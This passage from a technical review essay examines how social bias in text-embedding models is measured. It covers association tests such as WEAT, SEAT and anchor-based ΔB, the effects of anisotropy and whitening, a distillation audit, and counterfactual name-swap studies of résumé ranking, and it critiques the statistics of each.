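Each sentence vector is the average of the token vectors in the model's last layer. Both the original and the fine-tuned model process the same anchors, so the first number in r(x) always measures similarity to the same sentence, even if fine-tuning has changed the vectors.

For each group, the method takes 50 neutral target sentences about the group, 100 positive sentences and 100 negative ones. It then measures ordinary straight-line distances between their lists of similarities:

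B = mean distance to the negative sentences − mean distance to the positive sentences

ΔB = B in the fine-tuned model − B in the original model

For example, suppose there are only two anchors and one sentence of each kind. In the original model, the target sentence has similarities of 0.5 and 0.4, the positive sentence 0.5 and 0.6, and the negative sentence 0.2 and 0.4. The target is 0.3 from the negative sentence and 0.2 from the positive one, so B is 0.1. If fine-tuning reverses the two distances, B becomes −0.1 and ΔB is −0.2. A negative ΔB means the group has moved toward the negative sentences.

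Jeliński and colleagues tested this on Mistral, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on harmless examples and another on harmful examples, half from an existing dataset and half synthetic. They blended the weights of the two copies in five proportions, which gave seven checkpoints, counting the two copies, from mostly safe to mostly harmful. They did this once with full fine-tuning and once with LoRA, a method that uses less compute and adds small trainable components to the model.

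The outcomes came from text that the models generated. WildGuardMix measures harmful responses, DecodingTrust measures agreement with stereotypes, and ToxiGen measures toxic statements about particular groups. Each data point is one checkpoint and one group or topic. The correlations should be negative, because ΔB falls as bias rises. Asterisks mark the three that were not significant:

| Benchmark | Training | Mistral | Llama | Gemma |
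|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | Full | −0.67 | −0.68 | −0.37 |
| | LoRA | −0.61 | −0.65 | −0.04* |
| DecodingTrust | Full | −0.82 | −0.84 | −0.34 |
| | LoRA | −0.77 | −0.75 | −0.14* |
| ToxiGen | Full | −0.19* | −0.62 | −0.31 |
| | LoRA | −0.43 | −0.50 | −0.25 |

The correlation is significant in 15 of the 18 settings and reaches 0.84 in absolute value. It is almost always weakest for Gemma. Jeliński and colleagues think Gemma's smaller size is the most likely reason, but they didn't test other explanations, such as its tokenizer. They attribute Mistral's weak correlation on ToxiGen to the benchmark, because the more harmful checkpoints all produced about the same high level of toxicity.

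They also compared ΔB with simpler measures on the fully fine-tuned Llama models. The SEAT baseline is the change in the raw difference between mean cosines, without the division that produces d. CKA drift measures how far a group's vectors have moved overall, without regard to positive or negative sentences. Detection is the probability that a measure ranks a case where bias increased above one where it did not, so guessing would give 0.5.

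| Measure | WildGuardMix correlation | WildGuardMix detection | DecodingTrust correlation | DecodingTrust detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ΔB with anchors | −0.68 | 0.964 | −0.84 | 0.949 |
| SEAT baseline | −0.45 | 0.778 | −0.45 | 0.753 |
| CKA drift | 0.67 | 0.864 | 0.54 | 0.753 |

ΔB clearly beats SEAT at detecting increased bias here, and it also did better in the other two model families on these benchmarks. On ToxiGen, neither method was consistently better. The size of ΔB's lead is uncertain because the paper's main results give it a detection score of 0.89 on WildGuardMix for what appears to be the same Llama setting, which would put it only slightly ahead of CKA drift.

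CKA drift doesn't measure bias, yet on WildGuardMix it correlates with harmful output as strongly as ΔB does. The seven checkpoints lie along a single path from harmless to harmful training, so anything that changes steadily along the path will correlate with harmful output. On DecodingTrust, ΔB correlates much more strongly than drift, which is better evidence that the direction of movement matters. The data points also aren't independent, since every group's score at a checkpoint comes from the same model. On ToxiGen, for instance, nine groups and seven checkpoints give 63 points from only seven models, so the p-values are probably too small.

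The results support the anchor method better than they support the reason Jeliński and colleagues give for it, which is only partly convincing. They argue that fine-tuning moves a model's vectors to a different region of the space, which makes SEAT scores hard to compare. But SEAT uses only cosines within one model, and these stay the same if all the vectors rotate together. Fine-tuning can distort the space in other ways, and comparing 1,000 similarities at once may average out some of that distortion.

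ΔB was robust to rewording. Detection on Llama stayed between 0.89 and 0.91 across six versions of the target sentences, and between 0.82 and 0.90 across six versions of the positive and negative sentences. Calculating ΔB takes about three minutes per model, compared with 9 to 156 minutes for the benchmarks.

### Why change is easier to track than rank

A score on an association test reflects stereotypes, but also the model's tokenizer, how often the test words appear in its training text, and the spread of its vectors. These other factors differ between unrelated models, but fine-tuning a model changes them much less.

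Suppose a score is the sum of a model's stereotyping and an offset from everything else. Model A has stereotyping of 0.2 and an offset of 0.5, while model B has stereotyping of 0.4 and an offset of 0.1. A scores 0.7 and B scores 0.5, so A looks more stereotyped even though it is less so. If fine-tuning then raises A's stereotyping to 0.3 without changing its offset, its score rises to 0.8. This increase of 0.1 equals the increase in stereotyping because subtracting the earlier score removes the offset, even though its size is unknown.

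Researchers who alter a model can also deliberately create a wide range of bias. Existing models may differ too little in bias for a noisy test to rank them, and a study rarely includes more than 20. Jeliński and colleagues suggest that their method could also compare independently trained models, but their experiments only compare models with fine-tuned versions of the same models.

Comparing versions of the same model isn't enough to make association scores predict application bias, though. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues altered embeddings that started out the same, and WEAT scores still failed to predict application bias in most conditions. CEAT scores didn't track bias in predicted professions across versions of RoBERTa. Correlations were stronger when the measure also closely matched the application, such as when WEAT used the occupations in WinoBias.

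### Outcomes other than search

These studies measured outcomes in pronoun resolution, hate speech and toxicity detection, profession prediction and text generation, and none used retrieval or clustering. They tested static embeddings or general language models, not embedders trained contrastively for search.

ΔB is closest to search in one respect, because it uses averaged token vectors, as many embedders do. But it measures each group's shift toward negative sentences separately, without comparing groups. If fine-tuning moved the vectors for men and women equally far toward the negative sentences, both groups would have a negative ΔB, but the order of their résumés in a search might not change. A version for search would need to subtract one group's shift from the other's and use real queries in place of the positive and negative sentences.

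Such a test could be more useful to a team that fine-tunes one embedder on its own documents than to a company choosing between embedders from several developers, because the correlations were weakest across unrelated models. The team can compare each version with the last, using job titles and names from its own searches. It could also run those searches on both versions and count how many places each résumé moves.

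## Association scores on current embedding models, and how they depend on geometry

The correlation studies left out the models that developers train for search. Other researchers have run association tests on these models, including several commercial ones, and usually find clear stereotypes. But the way a model's vectors are arranged in space affects how strong the stereotypes look, and sometimes which group they favour.

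### Nineteen models and a counting test

Uriot tested 14 embedding models and five general language models for associations between occupations and gender, between character traits and age, and between ethnic groups and wealth. Uriot put each occupation into a short text, such as "I want to find information about a person. This person's profession is nurse." Gendered terms, such as "aunt" and "uncle", stayed as single words.

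Uriot's version of WEAT counts occupations instead of computing an effect size. It takes 18 occupations that people associate with women and 30 that they associate with men, and checks whether each is closer on average to 20 female terms or to 20 male terms. If a model had learned no stereotypes, about half of the occupations should be closer to the terms for their stereotypical gender. A binomial test against one half gives the p-value. In the eight highest-ranked models, between 94% and 98% of the occupations were closer to the terms for their stereotypical gender.

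Models that ranked higher on the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), which scores embedders on seven kinds of task, showed stronger associations on average across the three stereotypes, with a correlation of about 0.77. Uriot attributes this to better models capturing more of the relationships in their training text, including stereotypes. A weak model may have a low association score only because it represents gender poorly.

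To check for this, Uriot tested whether each model has a direction for gender. The method finds the main directions of the differences between paired words, such as "she" and "he", and keeps the one that best separates the female terms from the male ones. The measure of separation is the AUC, the probability that a random female term lies further along the direction than a random male term. Guessing would give 0.5, and Uriot considers bias scores unreliable when the AUC is below 0.8. On gender, multilingual-e5-large-instruct reached 0.96, but xlm-roberta-base, a general language model, reached only 0.72. A score of 0.72 is little better than chance, because the best of 20 random directions would typically reach about 0.7 on lists of this size.

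The counting test can also miss a stereotype. Four of the six models without an MTEB score got 0.38 on gender (18 out of 48) because every occupation, "miner" as well as "nurse", was closer to the female terms. Adding "This person is a man" did not change this. "Nurse" could still lean much further toward the female terms than "miner" does, and an ordinary WEAT would detect that difference.

Uriot also ran a small retrieval test with one embedder, UAE-Large-V1, using five statements about senior military officers, each in a female, a male and a neutral version, plus five unrelated sentences. For a neutral query about high-ranking army personnel, the male version of every statement ranked above the female version. Uriot concludes that the effect of gender bias can be severe, but in this test the effect depended on how many results were returned. The top seven included three male versions and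 one female version, while the top ten included three male and three female versions. All 15 relevant texts ranked above the unrelated ones, so a search that returned 15 results would have included all of them.

Adding a sentence to the query saying that the person's gender was unknown moved the female versions to the top of the ranking. The test used only one embedder, so it can't show whether models with higher association scores also produce more unequal rankings.

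### A hundred thousand single words

Chuthamsatid, Potka and Thomo, in *Word Embedding Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five embedders on up to 100,000 common English words, each embedded on its own. They used a single-category version of WEAT, which gives each word w its own effect size:

d(w) = [mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B] ÷ standard deviation of w's cosines with all the words in A and B

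Here A is eight female words, such as "she" and "daughter", and B is eight male words, such as "he" and "son". A positive score means the word leans female. Scores were also computed for 622 words that all five models place close to the names of big technology companies, and 1,120 words close to the names of top universities. The table shows the percentage of words that lean female.

| Embedder | All 100,000 words | Technology words | University words |
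|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 63% | 69% | 77% |
| BGE-M3 | 54% | 52% | 53% |
| Cohere embed-english-v3.0 | 33% | 19% | 39% |
| Google text-embedding-004 | 29% | 19% | 19% |
| Microsoft E5-large-v2 | 14% | 10% | 18% |

For BGE-M3, the paper's table has 54% of all words leaning female, but its text has 54% leaning male.

Chuthamsatid and colleagues conclude that most of the models have a male bias and that OpenAI's reverses it. But a model's overall lean can come from something that all its vectors share. Suppose every word's vector w is the sum of a common part m and a part u of its own. If ā and b̄ are the averages of the female and male vectors, each scaled to length 1, then the sign of a word's score is the sign of:

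w · (ā − b̄) = m · (ā − b̄) + u · (ā − b̄)

The first term is the same for every word. If it is negative and large enough, almost the whole vocabulary scores as male, including words that have nothing to do with gender. This could happen simply because "his" is more common than "hers".

Comparing a group of words with the model's whole vocabulary largely removes this shared lean. Measured this way, technology words lean male by 14 percentage points in Cohere's model, 10 in Google's and 4 in Microsoft's, but lean female by 6 in OpenAI's. The results for university words change more. In Cohere's and Microsoft's models, these words seem to be associated with men when scored alone, but they lean slightly female compared with the rest of each model's vocabulary.

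The race results are harder to interpret because the test can't separate the effects of race and word frequency. Between 81% and 96% of the words lay closer to the list for White people than to the list for Black people. But the White list is mostly nationalities such as "American", "British" and "French", while the Black list includes "Congolese", "Haitian" and "Kenyan". The words on the White list are much more common in English.

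A small change of wording can reverse a result. *Bias in Text Embedding Models* (Rakivnenko, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) compared occupations with "woman" and "man", then with "girl" and "boy", in nine models. In Cohere's model, "lawyer" and "accountant" were closer to "man" than to "woman", but closer to "girl" than to "boy". In Llama 2, every occupation was closer to the female words, which again suggests a shared lean.

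Single words are reasonable input for a search embedder, since people do type queries like "nurse". Tests on single words can show that a model has learned an association, and which words have a stronger association than others within that model. They don't show how far a name or pronoun moves the vector of a whole résumé, because that depends on the surrounding text and the pooling. Single words may also be unusual input for a model trained on sentences. For this reason, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, instead averaged each word's vector over up to 20 real sentences.

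### What developers report

OpenAI's embeddings guide used to describe association tests. The version for text-embedding-ada-002 reports that the company tested its embedding models with SEAT and with Winogender, which tests how models resolve pronouns. The models associated European American names with positive sentiment more strongly than they did African American names, and associated negative stereotypes with Black women. The guide gives no scores. It presents the findings as evidence that such bias exists and recommends that customers run tests for their own uses. That fits May and colleagues' view that SEAT can detect bias but can't show its absence.

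OpenAI's announcement of ada-002, *New and improved embedding model*, referred readers to the section on limitations and risks in OpenAI's embeddings guide. The later guide to the text-embedding-3 models, *Vector embeddings*, no longer has that section, and it includes MTEB scores but no bias results.

Google's model card, *embeddinggemma 300m*, describes how the company filtered harmful, illegal and sensitive material out of the training data. Filtering may reduce some associations, but it doesn't measure those that remain. Rakivnenko and colleagues note that leading developers test for bias on widely varying benchmarks, so buyers can't easily compare the developers' results.

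### Whole biographies instead of word lists

Yadav (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, audited six embedding models of the kind that recruitment systems use to match people with jobs. Yadav works for the staffing company Randstad but used none of its data or production models. Yadav rejects WEAT because it relies on short word lists and does not extend naturally to documents such as résumés, and rejects SEAT because its template sentences are short and artificial.

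The objection to the standard lists is sound, but the WEAT formula works with texts of any length. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* applied it to full job descriptions in two embedding models and found large effects. Its other experiments show why such a score may be a poor guide to behaviour. Chat models acting as recruiters rated how well jobs suited a female candidate, giving an average of 6.72 out of 10 to postings in assertive language and 7.53 to those in cooperative language. The difference remained when the researchers removed the job titles, but it was not significant when they showed only the titles. Yet the titles had WEAT effect sizes of 1.42 and 1.45 in the two embedding models, at least as high as those of the descriptions. The paper treats its WEAT results as indirect evidence because the embedding models were not the models that gave the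 ratings.

Yadav used two other datasets. Bias-in-Bios contains real biographies labelled by gender and by one of 28 professions, with 99,000 biographies in its test set. For each profession, Yadav computed the average cosine similarity between every man's biography and every woman's. Yadav treats a higher average as less bias because it means the model represents the two groups more similarly.

StereoSet gives each context stereotypical and anti-stereotypical completions. The score is the average similarity between the context and the stereotypical completions, minus the average for the anti-stereotypical ones. A positive score means the stereotypical completions are, on average, more similar to the context.

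### Hundreds of millions of dependent pairs

In an early version of the analysis, Yadav compared two models by pooling the similarities of all pairs within a profession, which came to about 290 million pairs for the largest profession. A standard significance test on the pooled pairs gave a p-value of practically zero for a difference of only 0.0046 in average similarity.

The test treated the pairs as independent, but they share biographies. Ten men and ten women, for example, form 100 pairs from only 20 biographies. If one man's biography is unusually short, all ten of his pairs may have low similarities. About 17,000 biographies of each gender would form 290 million pairs, with each biography in 17,000 of them. If the pairs were independent and their similarities had a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.000008, and a difference of 0.0046 would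 be more than 500 times as large.

The corrected test treats each profession as one observation, so each model has 28 averages. For each profession, Yadav subtracts the original model's average from the fine-tuned model's. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test then ranks the 28 differences by size, ignoring their signs, and computes one sum of ranks for the positive differences and another for the negative ones. If fine-tuning had no consistent effect, the two sums should be similar. If all 28 differences have the same sign, the two-sided p-value is 2 ÷ 2²⁸, or about 0.000000007, the lowest possible.

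Yadav also estimated the uncertainty for each profession by resampling biographies instead of pairs. This is quick, because for vectors of length 1 the average similarity of all the pairs equals the dot product of the two groups' average vectors:

mean of cos(man, woman) over all pairs = m̄ · f̄

For StereoSet, Yadav shuffled the "stereotypical" and "anti-stereotypical" labels 5,000 times and checked how often the shuffled labels gave a difference as large as the original labels did.

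Some models were fine-tuned by binary classification, which teaches a model to separate relevant from irrelevant pairs of texts. Others were fine-tuned by knowledge distillation, which trains a model to reproduce the outputs of another model, the teacher. Asterisks mark results with a p-value below 0.05.

| Model | Bias-in-Bios similarity | Change from E5-Base | StereoSet, profession | StereoSet, race | StereoSet, gender |
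|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBSE | 0.383 | | 0.0037 | 0.0060* | 0.0017 |
| E5-Base | 0.776 | | 0.0018 | 0.0094* | −0.0017 |
| E5-Base, classification | 0.764 | −0.012 | −0.0002 | 0.0135 | 0.0142 |
| E5-Base, distilled | 0.599 | −0.177* | 0.0129* | −0.0004 | 0.0132* |
| E5-Large, classification | 0.719 | −0.057* | −0.0015 | 0.0127 | 0.0064 |
| E5-Large, distilled | 0.585 | −0.191* | 0.0066* | 0.0073* | 0.0025 |

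Both distilled models reached the lowest possible p-value, so similarity between men's and women's biographies fell in all 28 professions. Yadav concludes that distillation increases bias and that classification training does not detectably change it. The evidence is less clear for the larger models, because the audit had no untuned E5-Large to compare them with.

The p-values apply only to these particular models. One distilled model differs consistently from its original across the 28 professions, but distilling the model again with other data or settings might not have the same effect. Testing that would require using separate training runs, rather than professions, as the observations.

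### What happened after centring

Yadav then checked whether the drop depended on the overall arrangement of the vectors. One change was mean-centring, which subtracts the average vector from every vector and so removes the part they all share. Another was removing the top principal components, the few directions in which the vectors vary most. After these changes, the difference between the distilled and original models was unstable and sometimes reversed.

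An invented example shows how a real drop in similarity can say nothing about gender:

| Average similarity between | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Two people in different professions | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| A man and a woman in the same profession | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Two people of the same gender and profession | 0.79 | 0.61 |

Similarity between men and women in the same profession falls by 0.18, close to the real result. But similarity falls for other pairs too, and the gap between same-gender and cross-gender pairs is still 0.01. Similarity between men and women who share a profession now exceeds similarity between people in different professions by 0.20, up from 0.03. Centring removes much of the similarity that all the biographies share, so a centred score could rise while the raw score falls.

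Distillation could easily cause such a general drop. The paper's example of a distillation loss, MarginMSE, compares the difference between a good match's score and a bad match's score with the same difference in the teacher, so lowering all the similarities by the same amount would leave the loss unchanged. Yadav suggests instead that distillation compresses and preserves subtle demographic information from the teacher. Copying alone can't explain the drop from 0.776 to 0.599, because the smaller distilled model's teacher was the original E5-Base, the model it is compared with, and a perfect copy would also have scored 0.776.

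Because of the centring result, Yadav does not treat the drop in similarity as conclusive and relies on StereoSet for support. StereoSet scores are differences between similarities, so a uniform drop cancels out. Stretching the similarities would still increase the scores, but probably not enough to explain the result for professions. Distillation increased the average distance from perfect similarity in Bias-in-Bios by a factor of about 1.8, from 0.224 to 0.401. A stretch of that size would raise E5-Base's profession score from 0.0018 to about 0.003, well below the reported 0.0129.

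The StereoSet evidence is mixed in other ways. The race score fell from 0.0094 to almost zero after distillation, contrary to the audit's conclusion. On gender, the classification model scored slightly higher than the distilled one, though the classification model's result was not significant. The tests also compare each score with zero, not with the original model's score. Distillation may well have strengthened stereotypes about professions in this model, but the audit doesn't show a general increase in bias.

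### The missing within-gender comparison

Anisotropy also makes raw similarities misleading to compare across model families. LaBSE's score of 0.383, by far the lowest in the audit, would make it the most biased model on the paper's scale, but its similarities may just be lower overall. Yadav notes that baseline similarities differ between the two families for reasons unrelated to bias, and limits the main comparisons to E5 models. The same problem affects the nine-model comparison by Rakivnenko and colleagues, who call Amazon's embedder more sharply biased than others. The largest gaps were around 0.15 for Amazon's model and about 0.035 for AI21's, but the comparison doesn't adjust for how widely each model's similarities are spread.

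The centring check shows that even comparisons within one family can fail, because fine-tuning changes the geometry too. What the audit lacks is the similarity between two men, or two women, in the same profession. With large groups, these averages are close to m̄ · m̄ and f̄ · f̄, which gives a simple measure of the gender gap:

(m̄ · m̄ + f̄ · f̄) ÷ 2 − m̄ · f̄ = ½ |m̄ − f̄|²

This is half the squared distance between the average man's vector and the average woman's. It doesn't change when the tester subtracts the same vector from every biography's vector, as long as the vectors aren't rescaled afterwards. In the invented example it is 0.01 for both models, even though cross-gender similarity fell by 0.18.

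The measure still grows if fine-tuning spreads all the vectors apart. A tester could allow for this by repeatedly splitting the same biographies into two random groups and reporting how much larger the real gap is than the random gaps. Even then, part of the gap may come from real differences between the biographies rather than from stereotypes.

### Whitening before an association test

WEAT's effect size is less exposed to these problems than a raw similarity, because shifting or rescaling all the cosines together leaves it unchanged. Anisotropy can still distort it if the dominant directions affect some words more than others. Ono and colleagues tried to correct for this with whitening, which centres the vectors and then rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction:

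z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Here x is the original vector, μ is the average vector, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the vectors vary in each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. Removing top components deletes the dominant directions, whereas whitening shrinks them and enlarges the weak ones.

They ran the ten original WEAT tests on seven models, before and after whitening. Two of the models were versions of BERT and RoBERTa trained with SimCSE, a contrastive method for sentence embeddings. Of the 70 results, 12 lost statistical significance and 10 gained it. The table shows some of the larger changes. The second column gives the average cosine between randomly chosen vectors, which would be near zero without anisotropy.

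| Model | Average cosine | Test | d before | d after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | Instruments/weapons, pleasant/unpleasant | −0.87 | 1.05 |
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | Mathematics/arts, male/female terms | −0.58 | 0.69 |
| GloVe | 0.192 | European/African American names (largest test) | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| SimCSE-BERT | 0.386 | Mathematics/arts, male/female terms | 0.47 | 1.18 |
| SimCSE-RoBERTa | 0.475 | Male/female names, career/family | 1.61 | 0.99 |
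| SimCSE-RoBERTa | 0.475 | Instruments/weapons, pleasant/unpleasant | 1.47 | 0.15 |

For GPT-2, the whitened scores are probably more trustworthy. Its vectors all point in nearly the same direction, and whitening raised the correlation between their cosines and human ratings of word similarity from 0.263 to 0.620. Whitening also produced the expected result for instruments and weapons, a control that GPT-2 had failed without it.

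The case for whitening is much weaker for the contrastive models, which are closer to search embedders. Whitening did not significantly change their agreement with human ratings of words, and it lowered their agreement with ratings of sentences, from 0.840 to 0.786 for SimCSE-BERT and from 0.845 to 0.811 for SimCSE-RoBERTa. It also removed most of the instruments and weapons association in SimCSE-RoBERTa. Whitening changed whether seven of the 20 results for these two models were significant, but the experiment does not show that the new results are more accurate. Ono and colleagues recommend reporting results with and without whitening, which is sensible when the two disagree this much.

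For search, the relevant vectors are the ones the system compares. The component that all document vectors share adds roughly the same amount to each document's similarity to a query, so it has little effect on the ranking. A dominant direction in which the documents differ does affect the ranking, and whitening shrinks it. An association that disappears after whitening can therefore still change the ranking in a search that uses the original vectors.

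## Rankings when only a name or racial label changes: résumés and police reports

Association scores describe an embedder's vectors. To measure the embedder's effect on a ranking, a researcher can use counterfactual substitution, which means changing only a name or group label in a document, ranking it again, and recording how far it moves. Labour economists have long tested employers in a similar way, with correspondence audits. They send out résumés that match in everything relevant to the job but carry names associated with different groups, and compare the replies. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes these audits as the gold standard for causal claims about discrimination, because the comparison is built into the design.

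The method suits embedders because a tester can rank thousands of versions of the same résumé in minutes. But names are imperfect stand-ins for groups, because they also differ in how common they are and how a tokenizer splits them.

### Measuring a changed ranking

Non-uniformity measures whether some groups get more than their share of the top places. Suppose 100 résumés each exist in four versions, with the name of a Black woman, a white woman, a Black man or a white man. The embedder ranks all 400 against a job description, and the tester takes the top 10%. If names made no difference, each group would hold about ten of the 40 places. A chi-squared test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

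Exclusion measures how often a change of name costs a résumé its place:

exclusion = number of résumés in the top n that fall out after the change ÷ n

Rank displacement measures how far a document moves in either direction:

displacement = | rank after the change − rank before it |

These measures can lead to different conclusions. Suppose women's names move half the résumés up ten places and the other half down ten. The average displacement is 10, and some résumés probably drop out of the top 5, but women as a group have neither gained nor lost. If women's names instead moved every résumé down one place, the average displacement would be only 1, but all of it would disadvantage women.

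### Three embedders and 27 tests

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedders built on the language model Mistral-7B: E5-mistral-7b-instruct, GritLM-7B and SFR-Embedding-Mistral. They used 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. They headed each résumé with a first name and the surname Williams, which is about equally likely to belong to a Black or a white American. The main experiment used 20 first names for each of four groups: Black men, Black women, white men and white women.

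They first checked that the embedders could match résumés to job descriptions. Résumés from the same occupation as the job description had a cosine similarity to it that was 0.0437 higher, on average, than résumés from other occupations. They then selected the top 10% of résumés for each job description and ran one chi-squared test for each combination of embedder and occupation, 27 in all. The table shows the share of tests with a significant preference.

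| Comparison | First group preferred | Second group preferred | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White / Black names | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Men's / women's names | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
| White men / Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| White women / Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26.0% |
| Black women / Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| White men / white women | 18.5% | 25.9% | 55.6% |
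| White / Black names of equal frequency | 22.2% | 51.9% | 25.9% |

The percentages are shares of tests, not rates of selection. Black men's names had a significant advantage over Black women's in 14.8% of the tests, but in a later summary, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) write that Black men's names were "selected only 14.8% of the time". Even a small difference in selection rates can be significant here, because at least 160 résumés are selected for each job description and many of them are copies of one another with different names. The figures for race also don't fit 27 tests, since 8.6% of 27 is 2.3, not a whole number.

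In the main experiment, the white names were about 5.5 times as frequent in a large text collection as the Black men's names, to reflect the sizes of the two populations. When Wilson and Caliskan used white names that were as rare as the Black ones, the preference for white names reversed (last row of the table). The main result is closer to what real applicants would experience, because their names do differ in frequency. But much of the preference seems to depend on how common the white names are, so the main result can't show that the embedders respond to race itself.

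Even the matching is rough. "May" occurs about 281 million times in the collection, more than "John", presumably because the count includes the month and the verb. The white women's names in the matched set include "Elmer", which is usually a man's name.

When Wilson and Caliskan cut each résumé to a name and a job title, the share of gender tests with a significant difference rose from 63% to 85.2%. All of the increase came from tests that favoured women. A result for short profiles may therefore not hold for full résumés, even with the same embedder and names.

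White men's résumés had significantly higher average similarity to the job descriptions than Black men's in only four of the nine occupations, although white men had the advantage in every selection test. The average includes many résumés with no chance of selection, while the selection test depends on those near the cutoff. Comparing average similarities, even on the actual documents, would therefore have missed much of the difference in selection.

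### Half of the top five

In *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025), Seshadri, Chen and colleagues tested four commercial embedders: mistral-embed from Mistral, embed-english-v3.0 from Cohere, and the small and large versions of OpenAI's text-embedding-3. They used a language model to write 525 synthetic résumés based on real ones, mostly from people in technology and academia. They added 1,175 real résumés from a public collection that covers a wider range of work, such as construction and fitness. They used 154 LinkedIn postings as job descriptions and 100 first names for each of the four groups.

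On average, 45.75% of the synthetic résumés in the top 5 dropped out when the name was changed to one of a different gender or race. With a cutoff of 100, every embedder still excluded more than 12%. OpenAI's two embedders had the highest exclusion rates and Cohere's had the lowest.

Seshadri and colleagues found lower exclusion on the real résumés, probably because the synthetic ones share more content, which puts their scores closer together. The same embedder can therefore seem more or less biased depending on who else has applied.

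The embedders also favoured different groups. With Cohere's, white women held the most places in the top 10% for 48% of job postings, and Black men did for 4%. With Mistral's, white men held the most places for 73% of postings, and white women did for 5%. If names had no effect, each group would hold the most places for about 25% of postings. These figures don't show how large the leading group's margin was.

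When Seshadri and colleagues tested each job posting separately, an average of 3.66% had a significantly uneven top group. The figure rose to 30.68% when they combined the postings for each occupation, an increase they attribute mainly to the larger samples.

Which embedder was fairest also depended on the measure. Cohere's had the lowest exclusion but the highest average non-uniformity, while OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small did best on non-uniformity but was among the worst on exclusion. One embedder can move résumés a little, mostly in the same direction, while another moves them a lot in both directions. A single association score can't correctly predict both rankings of the embedders.

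### What typos and line breaks did

A résumé might drop out of the top 5 because the embedder responds to race or gender, or because it responds to any edit. To separate these explanations, Seshadri and colleagues tested three kinds of edit unrelated to demographic group. They replaced a name with another of similar frequency from the same group, replaced ten random characters with ones from neighbouring keys to imitate typos, or replaced line breaks with spaces.

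| Change | Average exclusion, synthetic résumés | Average exclusion, real résumés |
|---|---|---|
| Name of another gender | 31.78% | 25.47% |
| Name of another race | 31.66% | 25.40% |
| Line breaks replaced by spaces | 27.98% | 15.35% |

Seshadri and colleagues describe exclusion as "highly similar" whether a name was swapped for another from the same group or the gender or race was changed. This fits Manchanda and Shivaswamy's finding that a shared name can raise similarity more than a shared plot. Most embedders were more sensitive to names than to line breaks, and least sensitive to typos. The main exception was mistral-embed, which excluded 72.76% of the top 5 when only the line breaks changed.

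This makes it hard to read every exclusion as social bias. Suppose changing "Emily" to "Lakisha" pushed 46% of résumés out of the top 5, and changing "Emily" to "Heather" pushed out 44%. Only about two percentage points could then be attributed to race, because the change to "Heather" produces the rest too. Some exclusion is also expected because a résumé in the top 5 may owe its place partly to a name that happens to raise its similarity to the job description. Replacing that name at random will tend to lower the résumé's score.

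The direction of the changes is better evidence of bias. With mistral-embed, 63.28% of synthetic résumés left the top 5 when a man's name became a woman's, but only 27.93% did when a woman's name became a man's. General sensitivity to edits should affect both directions about equally, so it can't easily explain a difference of 35 percentage points. With Cohere's and OpenAI's embedders, more résumés dropped out when a woman's name became a man's than when a man's became a woman's.

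Seshadri and colleagues also added awards, clubs and volunteering to match each group. This increased exclusion by 16.41 percentage points for changes from white to Black, but by only 2.90 for changes from Black to white. The added text may differ between groups in other ways. In their example, Latoya Williams volunteers with Black Girls Code, while Heather Williams volunteers with Girls Who Code and also co-founded a club for women in technology.

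They conclude that some of the unfairness may come from general brittleness. That seems right, but it doesn't make the embedders suitable for screening, because an applicant who loses an interview over line breaks has still been treated arbitrarily. Brittleness may need a different remedy from racial bias, though.

### Changing grammar instead of names

*A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) measured size and direction separately. The team, from the freelance marketplace Malt, tested 11 embedders on 4,019 synthetic freelancer profiles in five languages. For 669 of the profiles, they made a twin that differed only in grammatical gender, such as its pronouns and the form of its job titles. They ranked each version separately against the same unchanged competing profiles.

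For each pair, they subtracted the feminine version's rank from the masculine version's. The direction score weights these differences by their order of size and runs from −1, when every shift favours the masculine version, to 1, when every shift favours the feminine one. They also calculated how often both versions were in the top 10 when at least one was. The table shows some results for searches based on project descriptions.

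| Embedder and language | Both versions in top 10 | Average shift in places | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5 (base), English | 100% | 0.41 | −0.99 |
| E5 (base), French | 20% | 525 | −0.99 |
| Arctic Embed (m), French | 62% | 162 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3 (0.6B), English | 100% | 0.46 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 (0.6B), French | 83% | 106 | −0.22 |

In English, no embedder moved the profiles by more than half a place on average, so the extreme direction scores have almost no practical effect. The two English versions of each profile keep the same name and differ by only a few pronouns, so this small shift doesn't contradict the large effects of changing names. In French, the edits affect many more words. E5 consistently ranked the masculine versions higher, while Arctic Embed moved profiles a long way without favouring either gender.

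Most of the large shifts were far below the ranks a recruiter would look at. The study also didn't compare these edits with edits of similar length that leave gender unchanged, so the size of the French shifts may partly reflect how much text changed. This is less of a problem for E5's direction score, because sensitivity to arbitrary edits wouldn't favour masculine forms almost every time.

### Gender after the names are gone

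Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, tested how much gender information would remain if names and pronouns were deleted before ranking. They embedded the biographies from 24,000 synthetic applicant profiles with nine models, from the static GloVe and fastText to OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. For each model, they trained a classifier to predict gender from the biography's vector and a few facts about the applicant's qualifications.

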